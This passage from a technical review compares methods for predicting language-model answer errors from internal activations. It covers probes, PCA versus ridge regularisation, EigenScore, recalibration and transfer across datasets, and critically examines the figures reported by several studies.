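|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.791 | 0.743 |
| With raw activations | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| With Bayesian log ratios | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.795 | 0.770 |
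| With log ratios that ignore the earlier layer | 0.812 | 0.829 | 0.796 | 0.773 |

The Bayesian log ratios improved on the raw activations by less than 0.001 for every model. Simple bell curves fitted to each entry's change, without regressing on the earlier layer, did just as well. The activations clearly help, especially for Qwen3, but the Bayesian treatment adds no measurable accuracy. The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.871 to 0.896 on TriviaQA, well above semantic entropy, but those results come from an ordinary sparse probe.

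### The spread of the activations

Another family of scores measures how widely activations scatter, regardless of where they lie. For the last row of the opening table, suppose the model answers each question four more times. The new activations lie on both sides of the original along each axis, at a distance of 0.2 for the typical and remote questions and 1 for the borderline one. The score is the log-determinant of the covariance of these four points. Shifting them all by the same amount would not change the score, so the remote answer is rated uncertain only if its samples are widely scattered.

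EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE*, applies this idea to ten sampled answers. It takes the middle-layer activation at the last token of each answer and places these activations in the columns of a matrix Z:

E = (1/K) ln det(ZᵀJZ + αI)

Here K = 10, α = 0.001, and J subtracts the average of each activation's entries from that activation. The matrix inside the determinant is 10 × 10, so there is no need to estimate a covariance over thousands of dimensions from ten points. If all the answers are identical, nine of the matrix's ten eigenvalues equal α, and each contributes ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9 to the sum. The tenth stays large because J does not subtract the average activation of the ten answers. For this reason, the score only approximates the entropy that Chen and colleagues use to justify it.

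In tests on early LLaMA and OPT models, EigenScore had the highest AUROC on three of four question sets, while perplexity did best on TriviaQA. But in a later comparison by Vazhentsev and colleagues, which used five samples and a newer model, EigenScore had the second-worst average rank of the 14 methods.

Like semantic entropy, EigenScore can miss an error when a model repeats the same wrong answer, because the activation is the same each time. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this repetition by limiting unusually high or low activations in the second-to-last layer as the model generates text.

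Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, measure the spread within a single answer instead. If H has one row for the activation at each of T tokens and K now stands for HHᵀ, the complexity of the answer at that layer is

S₂ = −ln( ‖K‖² / tr(K)² )

where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries and tr(K) is the sum of the diagonal. Two tokens with the same activation have S₂ = 0, and two with equally long activations at right angles have S₂ = ln 2. The method adjusts S₂ for the answer's length and averages it over the layers to get a value S between 0 and 1. With U for the uncertainty of the answer's most doubtful tokens, based on their entropy and the size of their logits, the final score is

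GLU = (1 + S) × U

with the sign reversed here so that higher means more uncertain. Medina and colleagues want the first factor to expose answers that are confident but wrong. Yet it can at most double the score, so a wrong answer with U = 0.1 can never rank above an answer with U = 0.2, however complex its activations are.

GLU had an average AUROC of 0.676 over six datasets and three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.655 for the average log-probability of the tokens and 0.654 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The paper's main claim, that GLU is best in 13 of 18 settings, is based on a comparison with only two other methods. Against all four baselines in the appendix, GLU is best or tied for best in nine settings.

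The complexity term may also contribute little. In the closest test, multiplying LogTokU, an existing token-level score, by the same factor left the average AUROC unchanged at 0.574. Medina and colleagues find that multiplying S and U works much better than adding them. But in the formula as printed, S rises with uncertainty while the token term falls, so adding them would make the signals counteract each other. One additive version had an average AUROC of 0.454, worse than chance, which would be consistent with such a sign error.

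### Recalibration on held-out data

A Mahalanobis distance can be any non-negative number, such as 12.5, and a probe's output may be an inaccurate probability. Recalibration uses labelled answers held out from training to fit a function that converts either score into a probability. A probe usually separates right from wrong answers better on its training data than on new data, so a function fitted to the training answers would give overconfident probabilities.

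Platt scaling uses the logistic function, σ(a × score + c), and fits only a and c. Isotonic regression allows any function that never decreases. Suppose five held-out answers, in order of rising uncertainty, are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The second and third are out of order, so isotonic regression pools them and assigns the five answers error probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The zero is based on a single answer, which shows why the method needs much more data than Platt scaling. However, Platt scaling fits badly if the true relationship between score and error probability does not follow a logistic curve.

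Researchers often measure how well calibrated a score is by its expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Choi and Weber calibrated their emotion scores on a separate fifth of the data and report errors of 0.007 to 0.011 on test data.

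For Qwen3 8B on MMLU, Dakhmouche and colleagues found that isotonic regression reduced the calibration error of the answer letter's probability from 0.258 to 0.013, and that of a probe on raw activations from 0.033 to 0.026. After recalibration, the letter's probability had the lowest calibration error of all the scores tested on this model, but also the lowest AUROC, at 0.650 compared with 0.827 for the probe.

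Recalibration cannot correct how the boundary rule scores the remote answer. Both methods preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties, so the remote answer still gets the lowest estimated chance of error. If its score is below every held-out score, isotonic regression normally assigns it the same probability as the lowest held-out group, even though no answer in that group resembles it.

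## What accuracy is lost or gained with fewer dimensions

Using fewer dimensions can make a probe less accurate, because the discarded directions may contain useful information. It can also make the probe more accurate, because a probe with fewer weights is less able to fit noise in the training data. Published studies report both effects, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how strongly they regularise the full-width probe.

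### A direction with no signal can cancel noise

Suppose that c is +1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, and that an activation has two coordinates:

x₁ = c + n

x₂ = n + e

Here n is normally distributed noise with variance 4, such as the effect of an answer's topic, and e is independent noise with variance 0.25. For a normally distributed score with the same variance in both classes,

AUROC = Φ( gap / √(2 × variance) )

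where the gap is the difference between the class averages and Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

The mean of the first coordinate, x₁, differs by 2 between right and wrong answers, and its variance within each group is 4, so its AUROC is Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76. The second coordinate, x₂, has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the large noise term n and leaves c − e. The difference in means is still 2, but the variance falls to 0.25, which raises the AUROC to Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.998. A method that tested each coordinate separately would discard x₂ and reach an AUROC of only 0.76.

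The mean-shift direction also gives an AUROC of 0.76, because x₂ has the same average in both classes. PCA with one component does worse, at 0.64. The two coordinates mostly rise and fall together, so the first component is close to their sum and holds 93% of the variance. The second component, which is close to their difference, holds the other 7% and has an AUROC of 0.99.

The correction only works if its weight is about right. The score x₁ − bx₂ has within-class variance 4(1 − b)² + 0.25b². At b = 0.5 its AUROC is 0.91, but at b = 2 it is 0.74, which is worse than ignoring x₂. One such weight is easy to estimate, but a probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has thousands, and their errors add up.

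Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, describes a similar pattern in Qwen3 1.7B when distinguishing the model's refusals from its wrong answers, using the final state at the last token of each of 549 questions. The difference between the class averages has 96% of its length in the plane of the first two principal components, which is also where the wrong answers vary most. A trained probe's direction is 63 degrees from that difference and has only 47% of its length in the plane. Kazei describes the probe's direction as an approximation to Fisher's discriminant, which corrects for variation within the classes.

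### From one direction to the full activation

Lee and colleagues measured the loss on right and wrong answers from three datasets: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue replies from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial. They took the activation at the last token, at the best layer for each combination of dataset and model. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The AUROC values, from five-fold cross-validation, were as follows:

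| Input to the probe | Average | Range over nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-shift direction | 0.834 | 0.802–0.874 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 | 0.874–0.905 |
| All dimensions, no regularisation | 0.928 | 0.917–0.940 |
| All dimensions, strong regularisation | 0.952 | 0.937–0.963 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise how much the single direction achieves. Its AUROC is 0.334 above chance, which is 78% of the unregularised probe's margin of 0.428. However, it puts 16.6% of pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order, about three and a half times the regularised probe's 4.8%.

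Answer length does not explain these results. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.511 to 0.610, and removing its linear effect changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003.

The paper's "Fisher" column contains results for the raw mean-shift direction, as the text explains, so its average of 0.834 does not measure how well Fisher's discriminant works. In the two-coordinate example, Fisher's direction reaches 0.998 and the mean shift only 0.76. Fisher's discriminant with shrinkage averaged 0.920, closing 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the regularised probe, so most of the mean shift's loss comes from ignoring how activations vary within each class.

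The study's removal experiment can't measure how important the other directions are, because removing the mean difference brings a linear probe to chance almost by construction. The results vary slightly around chance, from 0.490 to 0.506, because the means come from the training data and differ slightly in the test data.

How much regularisation contributes is also uncertain. The table above gives 0.928 without it, but another table in the paper gives 0.950 for what appears to be the same probe. If the second figure were right, regularisation would add only 0.002. Results for the instruction-tuned versions of the models are more consistent with the first figure, since a penalty 1,000 times stronger than the usual default raised their average AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

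### SVD and partial least squares

The loss from using k directions depends heavily on how one chooses them. Lee and colleagues compared SVD, which ignores the labels, with partial least squares (PLS), which uses them. The values are averages over the three models:

| Directions | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, k = 5 | 0.795 | not reported | not reported |
| SVD, k = 100 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
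| PLS, k = 2 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| PLS, k = 5 | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| All dimensions | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 |

On TruthfulQA, five PLS directions do as well as 100 SVD directions and much better than five SVD directions. But two PLS directions do worse than 100 SVD directions on all three datasets. The paper's conclusion that methods aimed at the mean shift "strictly dominate" those that capture general variance therefore holds only for some values of k, the number of directions.

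No reduced version matches the full probe. Five PLS directions come closest, with losses of 0.014, 0.013 and 0.006.

Those five directions also do better than a set made up of the mean shift and four other directions, averaging 0.941 compared with 0.891. Both sets contain five directions, including the mean shift, so the gap must come from the other four or from how the probes weight them. In the two-coordinate example, PLS would find the noise-cancelling coordinate x₂ at its second step.

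A probe can also use a subset of the activation's entries. Lee and colleagues ranked entries with a regression that sets many weights to zero, then trained a new probe on the highest-ranked ones. The average AUROC was 0.896 with 50 entries, 0.919 with 100 and 0.933 with 200. Even 100 random entries gave 0.840, slightly more than the mean-shift direction, which combines all the entries. Only four entries ranked in the top 20 in all five cross-validation folds. Many different subsets evidently carry much of the same information, so the ranking does not show where the signal is located.

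Small neural networks also did worse with PCA. On the instruction-tuned models, a network given 64 principal components had an average AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer, compared with 0.950 for one given the whole activation. At the last layer, the figures were 0.883 and 0.908.

Adding dimensions does not always help. When Lee and colleagues joined the activations from layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each model, the AUROC was 0.870, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer alone. Since the joined vector contains the middle layer's activation, the drop must come from fitting the larger probe. HARP's accuracy also fell when its subspace grew from 256 to 1,024 directions. Training a separate probe on each of five layers and averaging their outputs avoided the problem and gave an AUROC of 0.954, about the same as the best single layer.

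### When labels are scarce

A probe on all dimensions does better than a low-dimensional one only when there are enough labelled answers. Lee and colleagues found that, on average over six combinations of model and dataset, PLS with three directions did better with 200 or fewer labelled answers and the full probe did better with 500 or more.

A probe on three coordinates has only three weights and a constant, whereas a full probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights. PLS is still limited by the shortage of labels, because it uses the same labels to choose its directions. But it can combine the activation's entries in far fewer ways than a full probe can, so it is less able to fit noise.

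The crossover between 200 and 500 labelled examples is not a general rule. It could shift with the strength of the penalty, since the best setting for several thousand examples may not be the best for 200. It could also differ for answers that the models write themselves. Many studies use label counts in or near this range. For example, Farquhar and colleagues trained their baseline probe on 400 examples per dataset, and Bakman and colleagues used 256. With this many labels, both a small subspace and a well-regularised full probe are worth testing.

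### Overfitting in the Grounding Probe study

Rathmayr and colleagues had far more labels, 15,090 responses, for their probe on a second model's activations, and yet reducing the dimensions helped a great deal at first. With the default penalty, the AUROC on the test set was as follows:

| Input to the probe | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
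| 1,024 components | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| 512 components | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| 256 components | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.881 |

Reducing the activations from all dimensions to 512 components raised the AUROC by 0.028 to 0.102. At full width, the probe on the 14-billion-parameter model had 5,120 weights, with fewer than three training responses per weight. Its AUROC was 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.801 on the test set. Across the four models, the difference between training and test AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 at full width and 0.009 to 0.013 with 512 components.

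At full width, overfitting also made the smallest Qwen model appear to be the best source of activations and the largest the worst. With 512 components, the order was reversed. The larger models have longer activation vectors, so their probes had more weights to overfit. Comparing models at full width with default regularisation could therefore wrongly suggest which one carries more information.

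The gain disappeared when Rathmayr and colleagues tuned the full probe's penalty, so it does not show that most dimensions hold only noise. They tried 11 penalty strengths both at full width and with 512 components, chose the strength using only the training data, and then scored the test set once. The full probe reached 0.886 to 0.900, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for 512 components at the default penalty. It scored higher for every model, by 0.006 to 0.010, and every confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Changing the penalty had little effect with 512 components.

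So the extra dimensions contained a little useful information, but the default regularisation was too weak for the probe to benefit from it. The mean-shift study is consistent with this. Its average AUROC was 0.929 with 100 SVD directions, 0.928 with all dimensions and no regularisation, and 0.952 with all dimensions and strong regularisation.

Rathmayr and colleagues disclose that they chose 512 components by AUROC on the test set. This biases the comparison in favour of PCA, because the full probe's penalty was chosen using only the training data. The bias is probably small, since the advantage of 512 components over 256 is at most 0.007, and for three of the four models its confidence interval includes zero. Correcting the bias would, if anything, increase the full probe's lead.

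Rathmayr and colleagues nevertheless kept the projection. Before the comparison, they had decided to switch to the full probe only if it was better by more than 0.015, and it was not. They considered the small loss acceptable because PCA with the default penalty needs no search.

A strong penalty also pulls the estimated probabilities towards 0.5. When Rathmayr and colleagues averaged the probe's score with that of a separate detector, replacing the PCA probe with the tuned full one raised the combined AUROC by only 0.001 to 0.004. But for the 14-billion-parameter model, the F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 0.011. Anyone who changes the penalty should therefore recheck the threshold.

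### Why PCA and regularisation can replace each other

Linear regression shows why the two methods have similar effects. Suppose we express the activations in principal coordinates. Let s² be the sum of a coordinate's squared values over the training data, which is the square of its singular value, and let b̂ be the weight that ordinary least squares would give it. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared weights. For each coordinate separately, it minimises

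s²(b − b̂)² + λb²

and the solution is

b = [ s² / (s² + λ) ] b̂

PCA followed by ordinary regression also multiplies each b̂ by a factor, which is 1 if it keeps the coordinate and 0 if it drops it. For λ = 10, and with PCA keeping the coordinates whose s² is at least 10, the factors are:

| s² | Standard error of b̂ | Ridge factor | PCA factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1 |
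| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0 |

The standard errors, which assume noise with variance 1, show why it makes sense to shrink the weights on the coordinates that vary least. When a coordinate barely varies, its weight can't be estimated precisely, so the estimate is mostly noise. Ridge shrinks these weights gradually, while PCA removes them at a cutoff. Adding a penalty after PCA therefore has little effect, which is consistent with the small difference it made with 512 components.

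The derivation applies to linear regression. Logistic regression has no such simple formula, because the influence of each example depends on its predicted probability. The Grounding Probe results and a test by Lee and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning is a good guide there too. Lee and colleagues whitened the activations, rescaling them so that all principal directions had equal variance. The penalty could then no longer suppress low-variance directions more than others, and the average AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790.

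In *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011) proved that if PCA keeps exactly the coordinates whose variance is at least λ, its risk is at most four times that of ridge regression with penalty λ. Risk here means expected squared error beyond that of the true weights. The worst case is a coordinate whose variance equals λ. Ridge halves the weight on that coordinate, which gives a quarter of the squared error that PCA would incur by keeping a noisy weight in full or dropping a useful one.

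A limit on squared error does not guarantee a good AUROC. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the principal directions have variances of 8.6 and 0.6. With λ = 1 on the scale of these variances and unlimited data, PCA drops the second direction, while ridge multiplies its weight by 0.38 and the first direction's by 0.90. PCA's risk is about 2.6 times ridge's, well within the limit, but its AUROC is 0.64, while ridge's is 0.99. Ridge keeps enough of the second direction to cancel most of the noise.

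PCA can also have much lower risk than ridge regression. Dhillon and colleagues give an example in which all the signal lies in one direction, and many weaker directions contain only noise. Suppose the strong direction has ten times the variance of each of 1,000 weak ones. In ridge regression, a small penalty λ leaves too much noise from the weak directions, and a large one shrinks the useful weight too much. PCA avoids both problems by keeping only the strong direction. In their example, the risk of ridge regression is more than ten times that of PCA for every choice of λ.

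*Double Descent* (2024) notes that ridge regression approximates regression on principal components when each direction's variance is either large or small compared with the ridge penalty. The difference matters when some variances are close to the penalty, and *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) calls ridge a very crude approximation in many settings. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) finds that optimally tuned ridge always predicts better when all directions have equal variance, but that regression on principal components can do better when a few directions have much more variance than the rest. Which method is better for a given model's activations therefore has to be tested.

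*EnsemHalDet* (2026), which detects hallucinations in models that answer questions about images, reports that PCA consistently improved its detectors based on hidden states. The activations had far more entries than there were training examples, so PCA may have helped by reducing overfitting. A stronger penalty might have improved a weakly regularised probe as much or more, so a gain from PCA over such a probe is not evidence that the discarded directions were useless.

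### A sweep in a small model

Kazei had so few examples that it was hard to avoid reducing the number of dimensions. The study used 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, and activations from Qwen3 1.7B with d = 2,048. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe for correctness trained on about 627 questions, which at full width is less than one example for every three weights. The probes used 16 principal components, which gave about 39 examples per weight.

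Kazei checked the choice of 16 components by repeating the analysis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. For each target, the accuracy at the best layer varied by no more than five percentage points. Sixteen was not always the best number, so there is no sign that Kazei tuned it to maximise the results.

A five-point range is large, however, for predicting correctness. The probe was correct on 82.4% of the questions, while a classifier that used only the question's text features, subject area and expected difficulty reached 80.0%. The activations added 2.4 points, about half that range, so the sweep does not establish that the number of components is unimportant for such a small advantage. Because the sweep stopped at 64 components, it also doesn't show how much accuracy the probe lost compared with a regularised probe on all 2,048 dimensions.

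The number of components mattered less for distinguishing refusals from wrong answers. Two principal components gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for 16 components at the best layer. Always predicting a wrong answer would give 73.2%. Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases, which may be why they differ from other answers along directions of high variance. A model's wrong answers have no common wording that distinguishes them from its right ones.

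In studies of other properties, the number of dimensions needed also depends on the target. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compared 100 principal components with the full activation. Using the components changed one probe's results by at most 0.006 in any test and lowered the other's by up to 0.017. *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for hierarchical structure in activations, found a much larger effect. Ten components captured about 90% of the variance in most layers, but the probe's correlation with the target rose substantially between 10 and 50 components, so the share of variance was a poor guide to how much of the signal remained.

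The loss in accuracy from using fewer dimensions also depends on the kind of probe. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that using only 64 components hardly changed the AUROC of a mean-difference probe. Such a probe does not correct for correlated noise, so it loses little when PCA removes directions that could be used for that correction. In the two-coordinate example, a mean-difference probe gives x₂ no weight even when x₂ is available. The result therefore doesn't show that a trained linear probe would lose as little.

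### Storage, fitting and inference

PCA followed by a linear probe does not need to produce the reduced coordinates when it scores a new answer. Let S be a diagonal matrix with the standard deviation of each entry, V the matrix of principal directions and a the probe's weights on the k coordinates. After subtracting the mean μ, the probe computes

a·VᵀS⁻¹(h − μ) + b = w·h + b′

with w = S⁻¹Va and b′ = b − w·μ. One can compute w and b′ once and discard the projection. In the earlier toy example, where d = 3 and there was no rescaling, the principal directions were (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). If the probe's weights on the two coordinates are 2 and −1, then w = (1.41, 1.41, −1). The result is one dot product with the original activation, the same amount of work as for a probe trained at full width.

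A probe's dot product takes negligible time compared with running the language model. For Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, it takes less than half a millisecond, while the model takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on average to process a response and its context. Reducing the activation from 5,120 to 512 numbers does not shorten the model's processing time.

Using fewer dimensions saves resources before a probe is used, by reducing the space needed to store activations and the computation needed to fit many probes to them. At four bytes per number, the activations of 15,090 responses take up 309 megabytes with 5,120 dimensions and 31 megabytes with 512. However, a 5,120 × 512 projection matrix takes up about 10 megabytes, and the projection matrix accounts for most of the 4 to 11 megabytes that each released probe occupies. Combining the probe's steps into one vector would reduce its size to about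 20 kilobytes.

Fitting probes at full width also takes fairly little compute. With 5,000 examples, Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to evaluate regularised probes on every layer, and about five more seconds to train the final ones. Tuning the penalty requires more fits, but no further passes through the language model if the activations are stored. Convenience is therefore only a modest reason to use PCA when the dataset is small enough to keep in full.

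The shortcut works only if everything after the projection is linear. LOTUS's random forest requires the coordinates themselves, as does a Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space. The system must then keep the projection matrix and apply it to each new answer. For 512 directions in a 5,120-dimensional space, this takes about 2.6 million multiplications, far less computation than running the language model. Storing only the coordinates has a more lasting drawback, because recovering the discarded directions later, for instance to train a probe for a different kind of error, requires running the model on all the answers again.

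## Whether low-dimensional representations transfer to new data

People train a probe on one set of labelled answers and then use it on others. A low-dimensional representation may help the probe transfer if a few directions capture confidence in general, since dropping the rest would remove what is specific to the training data. But those few directions may instead fit the errors of one dataset and miss those of another.

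The training data may not show which of the two has happened. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, g and s, each with variance 1 within each class. In dataset A, wrong answers average +1 on both coordinates and right answers −1. In dataset B, g behaves the same way but s has the opposite sign. If the coordinates are normally distributed, the AUROC values are:

| Score | Dataset A | Dataset B |
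|---|---|---|
| g + s | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| g alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| s alone | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Keeping only g lowers accuracy slightly on A and raises it a lot on B. But s looks exactly as good as g on A, so nobody could tell from A alone which one to keep.

It would be evidence that low-dimensional representations transfer to new data if directions fitted to separate datasets pointed the same way, and if a low-dimensional score fitted to one dataset beat a full-width probe on another. If the directions disagree and the low-dimensional score's AUROC drops as much as the full-width probe's on new data, that is evidence against transfer. A small drop alone doesn't show transfer, because a score with an AUROC of 0.55 on its original dataset is already near chance and has little room to fall.

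Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that truthfulness detectors trained on one dataset do not generalise to others, even though activations hold more information about truthfulness than researchers had recognised. They also found that activations can predict which type of error a model is likely to make, which suggests that different types of error have different activation patterns.

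### Mean-shift directions from different datasets

Lee and colleagues measured how well the mean-shift directions of their three datasets agree. They took the absolute cosine between each pair of directions, and also split TruthfulQA by question category into two halves and compared the directions from those:

| Directions compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
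| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| HaluEval and FaithDial | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.075 |
| Two halves of TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.855 |

The average absolute cosine between directions is 0.116 across datasets and 0.849 within TruthfulQA. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would average 0.013, so the datasets share something, but very little. Comparing with random directions overstates even this overlap, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and unrelated differences between them will overlap more than random vectors do.

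The cosine between two datasets' mean-shift directions gives a rough estimate of how well one dataset's direction separates the other's classes. Along its own direction, a dataset's classes are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If activations varied equally in every direction, the gap along the other dataset's direction would be 1.5 times the cosine. A cosine of 0.85 would then give an AUROC of about 0.82, and a cosine of 0.12 would give about 0.55, or 0.45 if the cosine were −0.12.

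Lee and colleagues find that pairs of datasets with higher cosines transfer better, with a correlation of 0.86 over six transfers. This is weak evidence, because the cosine is the same in both directions, so the three datasets supply only three distinct values.

Labels from the new dataset help only partly. When Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral's full-width probes with 500 examples from the target dataset, the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on the target dataset itself. They call this rapid recovery, but they don't report a probe trained on the 500 examples alone, so it is unclear whether training on the original dataset helped.

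They also suggest, but leave to future work, building a detector on the subspace spanned by the mean-shift directions of several reference datasets. This would directly test whether a low-dimensional subspace can generalise.

### Different errors or different formats?

The cosines may be low because the datasets contain different kinds of error, such as missing knowledge in one and exaggeration of a source in another. They may also be low because the datasets differ in artefacts, such as templates, labelling conventions and the writing style of the wrong answers.

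Lee and colleagues favour the first explanation because the cosine within TruthfulQA is about seven times the cosine between datasets. But both explanations predict a high cosine within TruthfulQA, since its two halves share a format as well as a kind of error. The split does show that a change of topic matters little. Bürger and colleagues' truth directions also worked on topics absent from their training data, as long as the sentences had the same form.

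The directions for HaluEval and FaithDial have the lowest cosine of any pair in all three models. This doesn't fit neatly with either account, because both datasets consist of dialogue replies and might be expected to be the most alike in format and type of error.

To show that the mean-shift direction is more than an artefact, Lee and colleagues added multiples of it to Qwen2.5 7B's activations as the model ran. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA changed by 0.058 over the range they tried, while ten random directions produced no systematic trend. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers. But the answer options come from the benchmark used to define the direction, so a direction that represents only the style of the benchmark's true answers could have the same effect.

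A better test would vary either the kind of error or the format while holding the other fixed. Lee and colleagues ran a small pilot close to this, using the same benchmark but changing who wrote the answers. They fitted a mean-shift direction to TruthfulQA's prepared answers and applied it to 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B Instruct wrote itself, of which 370 were wrong. The AUROC was 0.477, with a standard error of about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from chance. The direction had a cosine similarity of −0.095 with the one fitted to the model's own answers.

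The drop is smaller than it first appears, because the pilot's comparison figure of 0.943 comes from a trained probe on prepared answers, whereas the transferred score used only the mean-shift direction, which reached about 0.82 on TruthfulQA in the base version of the model. The pilot also gives no AUROC for a probe trained on the generated answers, so the signal in them may be weaker. Still, the two directions are nearly unrelated despite coming from the same benchmark, so the subject of the questions can't be the whole explanation. Prepared answers either contain different errors from the model's own or show signs of how people wrote them.

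### Nineteen signals under the same conditions

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu et al., 2026) compared 19 signals while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. The models answered questions from seven datasets in three formats: short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice. For each signal, the researchers trained a linear probe on about 800 answers from one dataset. They then tested it on held-out answers from that dataset, on other datasets with the same format and on datasets with a different format.

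The signals range from whole activations to single numbers. One of the smallest combines three numbers: the average token entropy and two measures of how much the activations differ from layer to layer. With u(l) for the average activation at layer l, rescaled to length 1, the first of these measures is

circular variance = 1 − ‖ average of u(l) over the layers ‖

The circular variance is 0 if every layer's activation points in the same direction. If two layers' activations are at right angles, their average direction vector has length 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29. The second measure is the log-determinant of the covariance between layers, which is large when the layers vary independently.

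The table below gives AUROC values for selected signals. The first results column averages over five models, and the other two are for Qwen3 8B alone, so only those two can be compared directly.

| Signal | Numbers per answer | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, averaged over tokens and layers | d | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Activation, last token and layer | d | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
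| Share of attention on the prompt | one per attention head | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 10 | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Mahalanobis distances | one per layer | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| Two layer measures and entropy | 3 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Log-determinant alone | 1 | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Entropy alone | 1 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

Whole activations work well on other datasets with the same format. When the format changes, the averaged activation's score drops by another 0.157, while the three-number signal's score drops by only 0.014 and ends up much higher. As hoped, the small signal transfers better to a new format, although it does worse on data like its training data.

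However, compactness alone does not make a representation transfer. The Mahalanobis distances are also compact but do worse than chance on new formats. One likely reason is that every answer in a new format may be far from the right answers in the training data. None of the 19 signals is a projection onto principal components or onto directions fitted to labels. The study therefore provides evidence that certain summaries of the layers transfer, but not that dimension reduction does so in general.

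Srey and colleagues attribute the log-determinant's apparent improvement on new data to an unstable sign. A linear probe on one number can learn little more than whether a high value means "right" or "wrong", and different training sets lead to opposite choices. If a number has an AUROC of 0.7 on some dataset with the correct sign, it has 0.3 with the wrong one, so the average is 0.6 when three of four training sets give the correct sign. Entropy averaged 0.389, so reversing every probe's output would have given 0.611. A fixed rule that high entropy means doubt avoids this problem.

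The advantage of the three-number signal may also depend on the model. With Gemma 3 12B Instruct, whole activations again lost much of their lead on new formats, but the ranking of the other signals changed substantially and no signal was consistently best. More flexible probes generally made transfer worse.

Srey and colleagues then split long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects into single claims. For Qwen3 8B, a linear probe on the last activation, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.782 on biographies and an average of 0.620 on eight other sets of texts. The AUROC of the three-number signal fell less, from 0.714 to 0.641. Token entropy, which needs no training, reached 0.682 on those eight sets. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the automatic judge had reference evidence for the training biographies but not for the other texts.

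Probes trained on compact signals from the seven question sets, with no labelled claims from the long texts, were among the strongest methods for Qwen. For Gemma and Llama, untrained scores were often as good or better, and some combinations of signal and subject performed close to chance.

### Agreement between layers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, also replace the activation with a comparison of layers. They apply a softmax to the entries of each layer's activation at a chosen token. The resulting numbers p are not word probabilities, since the unembedding matrix plays no part. For each pair of layers i and j, the method computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

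S(i, j) = Σ p(i, m) ln [ p(i, m) / p(j, m) ], with the sum over the entries m

For example, activations of (2, 1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1, 2) at another become (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), and their divergence is 1.15. Identical layers have a divergence of zero. A classifier made of many small decision trees then uses all the divergences to predict whether the answer is right.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, a quarter of the 4,096 in one layer's activation. This is a modest reduction compared with three numbers or the few directions of partial least squares, but the 1,024 numbers summarise all the layers.

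Badash and colleagues tested the method on tasks from Orgad and colleagues' study, together with MMLU, and compared it with a linear probe that follows the same earlier protocol. They measured ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the answers with the highest scores really belong to the class the detector is looking for. The table gives the method's AUPRC minus the probe's:

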